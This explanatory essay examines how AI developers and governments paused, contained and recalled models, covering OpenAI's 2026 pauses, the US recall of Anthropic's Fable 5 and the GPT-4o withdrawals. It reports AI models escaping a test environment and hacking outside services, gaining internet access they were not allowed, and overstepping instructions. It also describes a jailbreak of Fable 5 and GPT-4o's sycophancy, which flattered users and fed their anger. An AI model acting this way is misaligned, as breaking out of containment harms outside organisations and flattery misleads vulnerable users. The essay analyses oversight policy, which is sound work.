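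Psychologists have often found that people accept a bad outcome more readily if they think the procedure was fair. In 1996 Joel Brockner and Batia Wiesenfeld reviewed 45 samples and concluded that the procedure matters most to people when the outcome is bad for them. Jason Colquitt and colleagues (2001) reviewed 183 studies, mostly of workplaces, and found that people's satisfaction with an outcome correlated at 0.48 with how fair they thought the procedure was and at 0.61 with how fair they thought the outcome was. These correlations may overstate the influence of procedure, since people who like a result also tend to think better of the procedure that produced it.

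Peter Esaiasson and colleagues doubted that governments could gain much this way. *Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance* (2019) reports many experiments in which fair procedures made people more willing to accept a decision, but getting the outcome they wanted had by far the strongest influence.

Fair procedures do least to reconcile people to a decision when they see the issue as a moral one. Linda Skitka and Elizabeth Mullen surveyed Americans in 2000 about Elián González, a Cuban boy whose relatives in Miami refused to return him to his father. They asked the same people before and after federal agents took him. Respondents' moral convictions about where he belonged predicted how fair they later thought the process was, while their earlier opinion of the procedure did not. A well-run hearing is unlikely to reconcile someone who is convinced that a model could end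 humanity, or that delaying it will let her child die.

The timing of a hearing matters too. Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley (1990) let some students comment on a work target before the experimenter set it, others only afterwards, and the rest not at all. Those who spoke afterwards could no longer change anything, yet they thought the procedure fairer than those who had no say did, though less fair than those who spoke first did. This is encouraging for an agency that has to act before it consults, but an agency could also use a hearing to make people feel better about a decision it has no intention of changing.

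### When there is no time to consult

Some decisions can't wait for a hearing. European governments had days to decide whether to suspend a Covid-19 vaccine in 2021, and a model that is attacking other computers may leave its developer minutes. The people affected can still have some control over what happens, if most of the deliberation takes place before the emergency and the rest soon after it:

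1. **Beforehand**, a legislature decides which events justify an emergency order, who may issue one, and how long it lasts. A citizens' assembly can advise on the trade-offs.
2. **On the day**, the official publishes a short record with the trigger, the estimate as it stands, what she does not know, and the expiry date. She can keep dangerous technical details secret.
3. **Before the order expires**, she hears from people who depend on the model and people it might harm, and adds the missing items to the record. A different body decides whether to renew the order.
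4. **Afterwards**, outside reviewers compare the estimate with what testers have since learned, and the legislature corrects the rules.

Agreeing on the rules first makes it harder for an official to invent a trigger that suits her. The rules won't cover every case, because a new kind of model may fail in a way nobody listed. A law can allow an order for an unlisted danger but make it expire sooner, perhaps after a week, so the official has to defend her judgement quickly.

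### Whether temporary measures stay

Critics of emergency powers object that temporary measures tend to become permanent. The history of American pathogen research gives them some support:

| Measure | Intended length | Actual length |
|---|---|---|
| Flu researchers' own pause, from January 2012 | 60 days | About a year |
| Federal funding pause, from October 2014 | Under a year | 38 months at HHS, longer elsewhere |
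| Writing a replacement policy, from May 2025 | 120 days | 441 days, with research still suspended afterwards |

Virologists opposed the 2014 pause from the start, and Stanley urged the government in May 2016 to lift it as quickly as possible, but HHS took another 19 months to do so.

Expiry dates help less when renewal is easy. After the Paris attacks of November 2015, France declared a state of emergency that could initially last only 12 days. Parliament extended it six times, and by the time it ended in November 2017, a new law had made some of its powers permanent. But some measures do lapse. In 1994 the United States banned many semi-automatic weapons for ten years, and the ban ended in 2004 because Congress did not renew it. Its supporters could complain that a protection had disappeared without a vote on whether it was still needed.

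Officials may be tempted to keep renewing a pause because they risk blame for any disaster that follows its end, while few people will blame them if the pause delays a drug by six months. A pause may also end too soon because the developer lobbies against it. Requiring new evidence for each renewal guards against unnecessary extensions. To guard against a premature restart, an independent body can check whether the restart condition has been met. A legislature could also limit the number of renewals, after which it would have to pass a law to continue the measure.

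When a measure has an expiry date, it matters what happens if nobody acts. The 2024 pathogen policy let agencies skip the special review in an emergency, but only for 180 days unless they renewed the exemption. Epstein would have barred renewal because 180 days should be enough to complete a review. Letting the exemption lapse restored the safeguards, but letting a pause on an AI model lapse releases the model. For the most dangerous models, a law could therefore replace an expired pause with containment, limiting access to a few vetted users until the regulator publishes its reasons.

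## How developers paused and contained their models in 2026

No law set the terms when OpenAI and Anthropic held back their own models in 2026. In all four cases below, the company chose its own trigger and judged for itself when it had done enough. Neither company appears to have asked the public how much risk or delay it would accept.

| Measure | Evidence behind it | Restart condition | Who checked |
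|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's August pause | An attack by its own models, and signs of a dangerous new ability | Stricter security for each job, and "more evidence of alignment" for the largest run | OpenAI |
| OpenAI's September pause | A research model reached the internet | Security tests, repairs and better monitoring | OpenAI; outside reviewers had not verified its fixes to earlier weaknesses |
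| Shelved release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Unauthorised behaviour | None reported | OpenAI's researchers |
| Anthropic's delay, announced in November | No incident; the company raised its own standard | Anthropic's satisfaction with its progress | Anthropic |

### OpenAI's August pause

In July, OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and four other services, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI then found preliminary evidence that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might have reached the "critical" threshold for cyberattack capability in the company's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework.

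OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), a post of 18 August, describes more than the two-week pause that made the headlines:

- Immediately after the attack, OpenAI stopped research runs in which a frontier model could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It later let them resume one at a time.
- For two weeks it stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and earns rewards for succeeding, on the latest models it meant to release.
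- Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 18 August, as were many jobs involving Astra.

The restart condition for ordinary research jobs was easier to check than the one for the largest run. An ordinary job could resume once it ran in an environment that met the new security requirements, which an engineer can verify. For the largest run, OpenAI wanted more evidence of alignment, meaning that the model behaves as its makers intend and responds to human oversight. It didn't publish how much evidence would be enough, or what finding would have kept the run on hold.

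OpenAI was more precise about emergencies. When its monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue. Even a small chance of a real breach justifies a pause, because stopping one run for a few hours does little harm. The monitoring takes a lot of computing power, which OpenAI put at roughly 20 percent of the amount used to run the models it watches.

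Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was also rewriting the Preparedness Framework. The changes OpenAI described involved more monitoring and tighter security. But a company that revises its rules just after a model may have crossed one of its thresholds could also loosen that threshold, so outsiders would need to compare the old and new texts to judge the revision properly. OpenAI had so far promised only to involve external organisations as its approach developed.

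### The September pause and the restart

OpenAI paused again in September, after a research model gained limited internet access it was not supposed to have. The company resumed training and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to its 23 October post, quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. It barred internet access during frontier training from then on.

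Before restarting, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research environments. They found previously unknown weaknesses, which OpenAI repaired. This is good evidence that the tests were serious, but it doesn't show much about how many weaknesses remain. Engineers can estimate that number by having two teams search separately. Suppose one finds 20 flaws, the other finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's flaws, so its 15 are probably about half of all flaws, which makes the total about 30. Together the teams found 25, so about five are left. The real number is probably higher, because flaws that are hard for one team to find are usually hard for the other too.

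On 22 October the evaluators METR and Redwood Research reported that they had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had since fixed all those that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The fixes may well work, but three weeks after training resumed, the public still had no independent confirmation of them.

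A ban on internet access is easier to justify than a claim that a model will behave well online, because the ban doesn't depend on the model's intentions. It still relies on barriers like the one that failed in September, and when those fail, outsiders bear much of the risk. By late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents. These organisations had not agreed to take part in OpenAI's research and had no say in when it resumed.

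### GPT-6.1 Astra and the case for release

On 28 September, while training was paused, OpenAI halted the rollout of its new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* attributes the decision to safety concerns raised by OpenAI's own researchers, and reports that the company needed to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour. The October restart covered training and internal use, so it didn't settle whether customers should get the model.

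Deciding how much unauthorised behaviour to accept in exchange for capability is a value judgement as well as a technical one. Suppose a model oversteps its instructions in 1 of every 1,000 tasks, and monitoring catches 99 percent of those cases. If customers gave the model 10 million tasks a day, 100 cases a day would go unnoticed. How acceptable that is depends on whether a typical case is a deleted draft or an intrusion into somebody else's network, and on how much customers gain from the other tasks.

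A safety case would make such reasoning public for others to challenge. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context, and traces them to older safety-critical industries. OpenAI has its own guidelines on safety cases. For GPT-6.1 Astra, the main claim might be that the model stays within its users' instructions. OpenAI would then have to show that its tests resemble real use, that its monitoring catches most violations, and that staff can stop the model in time. A critic who accepted the test results could still show that the monitoring fails on the same unusual tasks as the model, which would make it wrong to multiply their failure rates.

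Some safety advocates think AI is not ready for rules that block a model until its safeguards catch up. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that contested judgement calls seem unavoidable given the state of the science. He and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, would rather cap the computing power that companies spend on AI research, which an inspector can measure more easily than alignment. But a cap also slows harmless research, and it gives a company less reason to build better safeguards, because they would not raise its limit.

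### Anthropic postpones a training run

On 30 November, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic would begin pre-training its next model in January instead of November. Pre-training is the long first stage in which a model learns from data. The company wanted to reach a higher standard of alignment and security before starting. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's explanation that the delay was precautionary and that no safety or security incident had caused it.

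Several headlines, including Nolan's (2026) *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, described this as a delayed release. Anthropic had separately paused the general release of some new models until it improved its misuse classifiers, programs that detect harmful requests. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* correctly distinguishes the two decisions. The distinction matters because a finished model can be stolen or misbehave inside the company before its release, risks that don't exist for a model that hasn't been trained.

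Anthropic used the time partly to protect its model weights, the numbers that determine how a model works and that a thief would need in order to copy it. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company set up highly restricted computing clusters and moved more than 100 additional employees to safety projects. Anthropic also said it had fixed more than 18,000 security issues, a number that is hard to interpret without knowing how serious they were. Amodei considered it typical of what AI was uncovering across the industry.

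Anthropic set a vague condition for restarting. WPXI reports that it would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January. Outside evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture already had employee-like access to its models, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). Anthropic's judgment of its own progress would be more credible if it gave these evaluators a written standard and let them publish whether it had met that standard before training began.

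Anthropic also began a trial in which it waits 14 days before using a new frontier model for research that would make future models more capable. Safety and security work is exempt. The wait is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require, and the company decides which research counts as safety work. A project that helps a model notice its own mistakes, for example, could make it both safer and more capable.

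### Is six weeks a long time?

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If a rival is three months behind, a six-week delay gives up half the lead. But Lifland's group estimated that postponing pre-training would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because research continues in the meantime. The group thought its model slightly underestimated the effect. If Anthropic kept up the 14-day wait throughout a period of rapid progress, full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later, and automation of nearly all office work about four weeks later.

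These estimates depend on a speculative model of AI progress, but they are compatible with Amodei's claim. Amodei was describing what Anthropic gave up by delaying, while Lifland was estimating how much time the delay gained for everyone else. The delay could have been a real sacrifice for Anthropic even if it hardly reduced the danger.

METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that pace, a company that lost six full weeks of a year would still make as much progress in the remaining 46 weeks as it previously made in 92. Anthropic lost less than that because smaller-scale research continued, as UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) notes. It also kept selling new products, and Tech Trenches points out that it had released two models on 9 November.

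Amodei argues for a "Race to the Top", in which a leading company shows that responsible practices are possible and its rivals copy them. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He admits that the strategy works best for a company in the lead, and that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field. thezvi complains that Amodei asserts without argument that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

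It is hard to tell whether the race to the top is working. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed flexible limits on how far AI could surpass humans. They did so only hours after Amodei's essay, so they may have prepared the proposal beforehand. A rival postponing a valuable training run of its own would be better evidence. According to a report summarised by Fudan University, one laboratory is unlikely to achieve much by stopping alone. The report proposes a pause only if leading laboratories in several countries stop together and others can verify that they have stopped.

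Some safety advocates were already criticising Anthropic. Nolan reports that more than 100 people protested outside its San Francisco headquarters on 19 November, the day its shares began trading, and called for a ban on using AI to build more capable successors. Days earlier, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. Lifland welcomed the essay as a step in the right direction but wanted companies to pause AI research as soon as possible while the United States tried to negotiate a slowdown with China. Amodei rejects a full pause partly because he thinks it is possible to build AI safely, and writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

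Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement, to $106.45. The rise is weak evidence that the delay was good advertising. Tech Trenches, which is critical of the company, notes that index funds had to buy the shares at that day's close, and that Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its prospectus of 26 October. Some investors therefore already knew about it. The price rise makes it harder to believe that shareholders saw the delay as a serious loss, but it doesn't show whether the company was sincere.

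### A promise to pause, and its revision

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to include a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Anthropic dropped that pledge in February 2026, and under the new version of the policy it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

A reasonable argument for the change is that if a careful developer stops and a careless one continues, the careless one may build the most powerful model first. But every developer can make this argument about the others, so a pledge with this exception restrains companies least when they are competing most closely, which is also when they are most tempted to skip safety work.

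The November delay went further than the new pledge seemed to require, since Amodei described the American companies as only a few months apart. That is to Anthropic's credit, but it also means that users and rivals can't rely on the company to do the same next time.

Anthropic had revised a commitment before. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported in May 2025 that the company had released Claude Opus 4 under the third level of its safety scheme without fully defining the fourth, which it had promised in 2023 to do. Anthropic replied that a 2024 revision had made that promise outdated, and that its current policy defined capability thresholds for the fourth level. The policy left out the detailed warning signs the company had originally promised, although a document on its website discussed the change.

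Some revision is sensible, because nobody in 2023 could have anticipated every kind of test. But a company that can rewrite its commitment just before it becomes hard to keep hasn't given outsiders much protection. The company could publish proposed changes some months before they take effect and keep applying the old rule to any model already in training.

### Whose wishes the pauses reflect

Most Americans thought AI was developing too fast, and the pauses were consistent with that view, but there is little evidence that public opinion led the companies to pause. OpenAI cited an attack and a capability threshold it had set itself, and Anthropic cited its own standard.

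Public anger may still have influenced the companies. CyberScoop notes that Amodei's essay came less than a month after midterm elections in which voters turned against AI, data centres and Silicon Valley's influence on policy. But Anthropic had disclosed its delay in the October prospectus, before the vote, so the election might explain the essay's tone but not the decision to delay training.

Employees seem to have had more influence than voters. OpenAI's researchers raised the concerns that stopped GPT-6.1 Astra, and Amodei's "race to the top" relies largely on what job candidates want. Staff know the technology and can leave, so a company has good reason to listen to them. But they are unrepresentative, since AI experts are far more likely than the public to expect to benefit from AI.

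OpenAI had no time to consult anyone while its agents were attacking other computers, but it could have used part of its 11-day pause to ask some of the affected organisations what they wanted to see before training resumed. Anthropic had more time because it wasn't responding to an incident. It could have published its proposed standard in October and invited comments from both patients waiting for new medicines and people who fear a catastrophe.

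Lifland thinks the government should be able to block a release or a training run, despite the many problems this would create, because he doesn't trust companies to weigh the risks and benefits of their own work in the public's interest.

### Who gets the strongest cyber models

A developer that contains a model must choose who gets access to it. This choice matters most with cyber models, because the same ability that helps a hospital find the holes in its network can help a criminal get in through them. Tech Trenches reports that Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June, and had probably given up a significant part of its several-month lead.

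The main reason to keep the list of users short is that each added organisation raises the chance of a failure. If each vetted organisation has a 0.5 percent chance per year of letting the model fall into the wrong hands, the chance of at least one failure within a year is about 22 percent with 50 organisations and over 99 percent with 1,000. If better vetting cut each organisation's chance to 0.01 percent, the figure for 1,000 would fall to about 10 percent. But strict vetting favours banks and large technology companies, which can afford the paperwork and usually have good security already. A rural hospital with two technicians is less likely to qualify, even though it needs more help.

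In a plan for cybersecurity, OpenAI rejects both unrestricted release and limiting the strongest cyber abilities to a few selected organisations. It argues that attackers can do real harm even with mid-tier models, while much of the world still runs old, badly maintained software. If that is right, keeping the best model from defenders leaves them exposed to attackers who don't need it. In another post, OpenAI accepts that no system can prevent all misuse without severely affecting defensive work, so it relies on several layers of protection, including access controls and monitoring, and accepts some misuse. OpenAI also sells access, so giving it to a wider group suits its business. Its argument may still be right, but this commercial interest is a good reason for someone else to decide how much misuse to accept.

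Some of the benefit can reach people who never get the model. While testing its defences in September, OpenAI found a flaw in Brotli, a data compression tool that much of the web relies on. Brotli's maintainers have since released corrected versions, so a hospital can now install the fix without access to any frontier model. Vetted users could be required, as a condition of access, to report flaws in widely used software to its maintainers. This would do less for the hospital's own badly configured machines, which outsiders won't inspect unless they are paid to.

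Other countries also object that if a few American companies own the strongest defensive tools, a European electricity grid depends on those companies' access lists and on a US government that can use export controls to shut off a model. A country could build its own model instead, but that would add another developer whose model might escape or have its weights stolen. Guaranteed access for defenders of public systems abroad would give them some security at lower risk, provided the guarantee covered a sudden withdrawal. An electricity company that has reorganised its defences around a model may be less safe after losing it than if it had never used it.

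## Recalling a model people already use

People who lose a model they already use may have given up their old tools, trained their staff on the model and adapted their software to it, whereas people waiting for an unreleased model can keep using the tools they have. The cost C in the break-even formula is therefore usually higher for a recall than for a pause, and it grows the longer people have had the model. The harm avoided is as hard to see as with a pause.

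The share of the risk removed, r, may also be close to zero if users switch to a substitute with the same fault. Anthropic argued roughly this in June 2026, when the US government forced it to withdraw Fable 5. According to Herrera and Nolan's *The week that changed AI* (2026), the government had never explicitly limited the release of a frontier model until then.

### Four days of Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they share one underlying model. Fable was available to everyone and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of vetted organisations.

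Researchers at Amazon soon found a jailbreak, which is a way of getting round a model's safeguards, and told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else, and they sent him to the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Events then moved quickly on 12 June:

- At about 1 p.m., according to a source at the company, officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down.
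- At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. It now needed a licence before any foreign national could use either model, even one who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic.
- By about 10 p.m. Anthropic had switched both models off for everyone, because it had no reliable way to check its users' nationality.

Lutnick's order amounted to containment because Americans could still legally use the models. It became a recall because Anthropic could not separate the people it was allowed to serve from everyone else.

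Anthropic complied with the directive but objected, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), that a narrow jailbreak did not justify recalling a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". It thought the same standard would stop nearly all new releases in the industry. The "hundreds of millions" presumably counts everyone who could have used the model, Fable, which had been out for less than four days. Few customers can have reorganised their work around it by then, so this recall was milder than one a year after release.

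On 26 June Lutnick allowed more than 100 American companies and federal agencies to use Mythos 5 again. Mythos had fewer safeguards than Fable but came back first, because officials knew who would use it. Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable returned on 1 July after more than 18 days offline.

The model came back with an added filter, which Anthropic says blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases. At exactly 99 percent, someone making 100 independent attempts would have a 63 percent chance of getting through at least once. Anthropic replies that what gets through is too vague to help an attacker, and it also monitors for misuse. The filter also stops harmless requests more often and passes them to an older model, Opus 4.8, so part of the settlement's burden falls on ordinary programmers.

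### How dangerous the weakness was

The two sides disagree about the facts, and much of the record comes from only one of them.

| Claim | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| Weaker models could do everything the jailbreak had made Fable do | Anthropic's tests; outside experts broadly agreed |
| The jailbreak opened the full cyber abilities of Mythos | Administration officials, mostly unnamed |
| Anthropic brushed off the warning | Unnamed officials; sources close to Anthropic deny it |
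| The government had approved Fable's release | Anthropic |
| Government testers found the old and new safeguards extremely strong | Anthropic's account of what they concluded |

Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* gives the fullest account of the official side. A senior official complained that Anthropic had not taken requests to fix the problem seriously enough. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, another official told Politico that the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". A source close to Anthropic answered that the first call contained no details to respond to.

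Independent opinion mostly favoured Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read Amazon's findings and thought the government's response "way out of line" with them, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Anthropic had given her the report, however. She and dozens of other security specialists also signed an open letter organised by Facebook's former security chief, Alex Stamos. According to SC Media's summary, the letter described models of this class as "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws. The signatories know the subject well, but many also use such models at work, so the recall affected them.

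Officials could have made a better case for the order than they did. Anthropic and its partners had tested the safeguards for thousands of hours, yet Amazon found a gap within days of the launch. Anthropic expected that somebody would eventually find a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. An official worried about the banking system could reasonably have treated a minor gap as a sign of worse ones and wanted more proof of safety before letting the model stay available. But this argument, known as the argument from inductive risk, applies equally to other companies' models, and Jassy had told Bessent that he was worried about all of them.

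### The missing threshold

Lutnick's letter relied partly on a rule about an "unacceptable risk" that a product will reach foreign military intelligence, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). He did not specify what probability or test result would count as unacceptable. Officials and unnamed sources gave reporters several other, conflicting standards.

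One official told Axios that any model at "Mythos level or above" would have to go through the administration. Fable would have exceeded that capability threshold on the day of its release, with or without a jailbreak. Herrera and Nolan cite press reports that officials wanted safeguards nobody could bypass, which many specialists think no developer can yet provide. The complaints about Anthropic's attitude suggest a third standard, based on how a company responds when officials contact it.

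There may also have been a different danger. *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites one unnamed source who said officials suspected a China-linked group had used Mythos. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic said the White House had never raised this with it. If Chinese access was the main concern, a new filter on Fable did little to address it.

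Without a threshold, there could also be no condition for restarting. When the controls ended, Lutnick publicly cited an evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models, but according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, it was unclear which changes or assurances had satisfied him. Anthropic had added the filter and promised the government early access to future models, staff to help test them and computing power for research. It was preparing to sell shares, and Bove (2026) points out in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the risk of another shutdown threatened those plans. Its acceptance of the terms is therefore poor evidence that it had changed its mind about the danger.

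Anthropic has since proposed scoring jailbreaks on four criteria:

- how far the technique takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how little effort it takes to turn into an attack
- how easily others could find or obtain it

By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low on the first two criteria. But Anthropic also called it relatively simple, which suggests a higher score on effort. Somebody has to decide whether an easy technique that adds little is worse than a difficult one that adds a lot. Anthropic is drafting the scheme with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, none of which represents the people an attack would harm.

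### Who was heard

Between Thursday evening and Friday night, officials heard from Anthropic, Amazon and at least five other companies, but customers had no chance to say what they would lose. Amazon's warning went against its financial interest, because it had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic.

Legion LegalTech, a Fable customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing that the order exceeded the government's powers. It had a serious case. The Commerce Department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting people use software over the internet was not an export, and Mayer Brown notes that Congress was considering a bill to change that. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that the rule Lutnick cited concerns military intelligence in certain countries, such as Russia and China, whereas his order covered the citizens of every foreign country.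 Legion got the model back a week after it sued, when Lutnick withdrew the controls as a result of private talks that did not include the company.

The government also left the public to learn about the order from the company it had restricted. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* said that Commerce could end the speculation about its motives by explaining the threat and what would resolve it. People had reason to speculate, because the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk earlier that year after a dispute over military use of its models. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that by the end of June the administration had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. That request makes it less likely that hostility to Anthropic fully explains the order, although OpenAI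 could keep selling its existing models.

### Reactions abroad

Britain asked for an exemption and was told there was "zero chance" of one, according to The Next Web (2026). It also reports that European organisations using Mythos to protect their networks, including NATO, lost access to it without notice. A restriction meant to prevent cyberattacks may therefore have left some American allies more vulnerable to them.

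European officials objected mostly to how Washington had treated them and said less about the size of the risk. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, wrote that Europe was "an economic opportunity, not a security risk", according to The Star's *EU tech chief says Europe 'not a security risk'* (2026). A European Commission spokesman told Euronews that emergency measures must not discriminate against partners, The Decoder reports. The Commission can ask a developer to recall a model from the EU market, but it has no power to keep one running there.

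Shamir (2026), in *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe*, lists politicians who rarely agree, including the French centrist Gabriel Attal and the far-right Jordan Bardella and Geert Wilders, among those whose reactions amplified calls for European control over AI. A recall intended to reduce danger may therefore increase the number of frontier developers.

### An update that flattered

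OpenAI's GPT-4o, which had been in ChatGPT since May 2024, shows how much the reason for a withdrawal affects people's reaction. OpenAI withdrew the model in some form three times, and gave a safety reason only the first time.

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. OpenAI changed the model's instructions late on Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million active users at the time, according to Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong*.

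Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers had said the model felt slightly off. They couldn't measure the problem, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it, so OpenAI went ahead. It later called this the wrong decision. The company had also started using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward in training, and it suspects this made the flattery worse. Users' approval is a poor guide to whether an answer is good for them, at least when the model's fault is telling them what they want to hear.

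### A removal that users reversed

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without notice. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit user whose post received 10,000 upvotes and who wrote that GPT-4o had helped them through "some of the darkest periods of my life". The day after the launch, Sam Altman promised in a post reproduced by Willison (2025) that Plus subscribers could keep using GPT-4o, and it was back by 12 August.

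OpenAI had not presented the removal as a safety measure, and its reasons for the reversal were at least partly commercial. *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations* (Ticong, 2025) describes customers leaving as well as complaining. OpenAI promised to restore the model for paying subscribers, who could put pressure on the company by cancelling. People worried about the model's effect on vulnerable users had no similar way to influence the decision.

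The protest was about more than companionship. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) analysed 1,482 posts from the #Keep4o campaign. About 27 percent expressed an emotional attachment to the model, 13 percent described depending on it for work or other practical tasks, and 6 percent did both, which leaves about two-thirds that did neither. Some posters objected on principle to a company choosing a model for them. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) examined posts from the first 48 hours after the removal and found that 78 percent of the Japanese ones expressed attachment, but only 38 percent of the English ones did. People who post about a loss are probably more upset than those who don't, so neither result describes GPT-4o's users in general.

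### The retirement of GPT-4o

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, giving users 15 days' notice. It explained that newer models offered more warmth and more control over tone, and that only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. These are product reasons, and OpenAI did not claim in the announcement that GPT-4o was dangerous.

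The 0.1 percent figure makes the group look smaller than it was. Even with the 500 million users of April 2025, it would be half a million people. It is also a share of all users, but OpenAI had brought the model back only for paying users. If one user in 20 paid, about 2 percent of those who could choose GPT-4o were still using it.

Business customers could use GPT-4o in their custom chatbots until 3 April, seven weeks longer than individual users could, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Programmers could still use it through the API, which connects other software to the model. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) says API access also ended in February, but OpenAI's pages contradict this. The people most attached to GPT-4o as a companion were probably individual users, who had the least time to adjust.

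### Attached users and users at risk

Some people had good reasons to want GPT-4o withdrawn. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI, alleging that the model had encouraged him. Other families filed similar suits that November. These are allegations, and a court has to examine what the model contributed in each case.

OpenAI published broader evidence in October 2025. It estimated that 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning. Clinicians it recruited compared answers in difficult conversations and judged that its newest model gave 39 to 52 percent fewer undesirable answers than GPT-4o, depending on the subject. OpenAI had a commercial interest in the result, but the comparison supports moving people in crisis to the newer model.

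If GPT-4o's last half a million users were typical, about 750 of them would show such signs in a given week. The real number may have been higher, because people who stay with a model for emotional support are more likely to be in distress. But a sudden withdrawal could also hurt these people most. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (2026) describes someone who had exchanged tens of thousands of messages with an AI companion during a lonely period. When an update made it more distant, the person felt rejected and grieved, despite knowing that it was software.

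If an attached user is an adult who understands the risk and bears it personally, they have a strong claim to choose for themselves, as a skier does. The claim is much weaker for a child, or for somebody whose delusions the model confirms. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* cites a researcher who treats the attachment itself as a danger, because a model tuned to people's emotions may lead them to oppose its removal. That may be true of some users, but it doesn't explain the objections of people who used GPT-4o for work, and a company could use the same argument to dismiss any complaint.

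I think the evidence justifies keeping GPT-4o away from minors and people in crisis, but not taking it from every adult on safety grounds. OpenAI was already estimating users' ages in most countries by January 2026, so it could have separated some of these groups, though with errors. It was still entitled to stop paying for an old product. But a company that withdraws a product to save money can give people more than 15 days' notice, because nobody is in danger while they wait.

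### Italy's ChatGPT order of 2023

Three years before the Fable order, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, showed that a government could block an AI service and state what would end the block. On 30 March 2023 it ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy. It objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for the mass collection of personal data to train its models, told people too little about this, and did not check users' ages. A fault had also exposed some users' chat titles and payment details ten days earlier. OpenAI responded by blocking ChatGPT in Italy.

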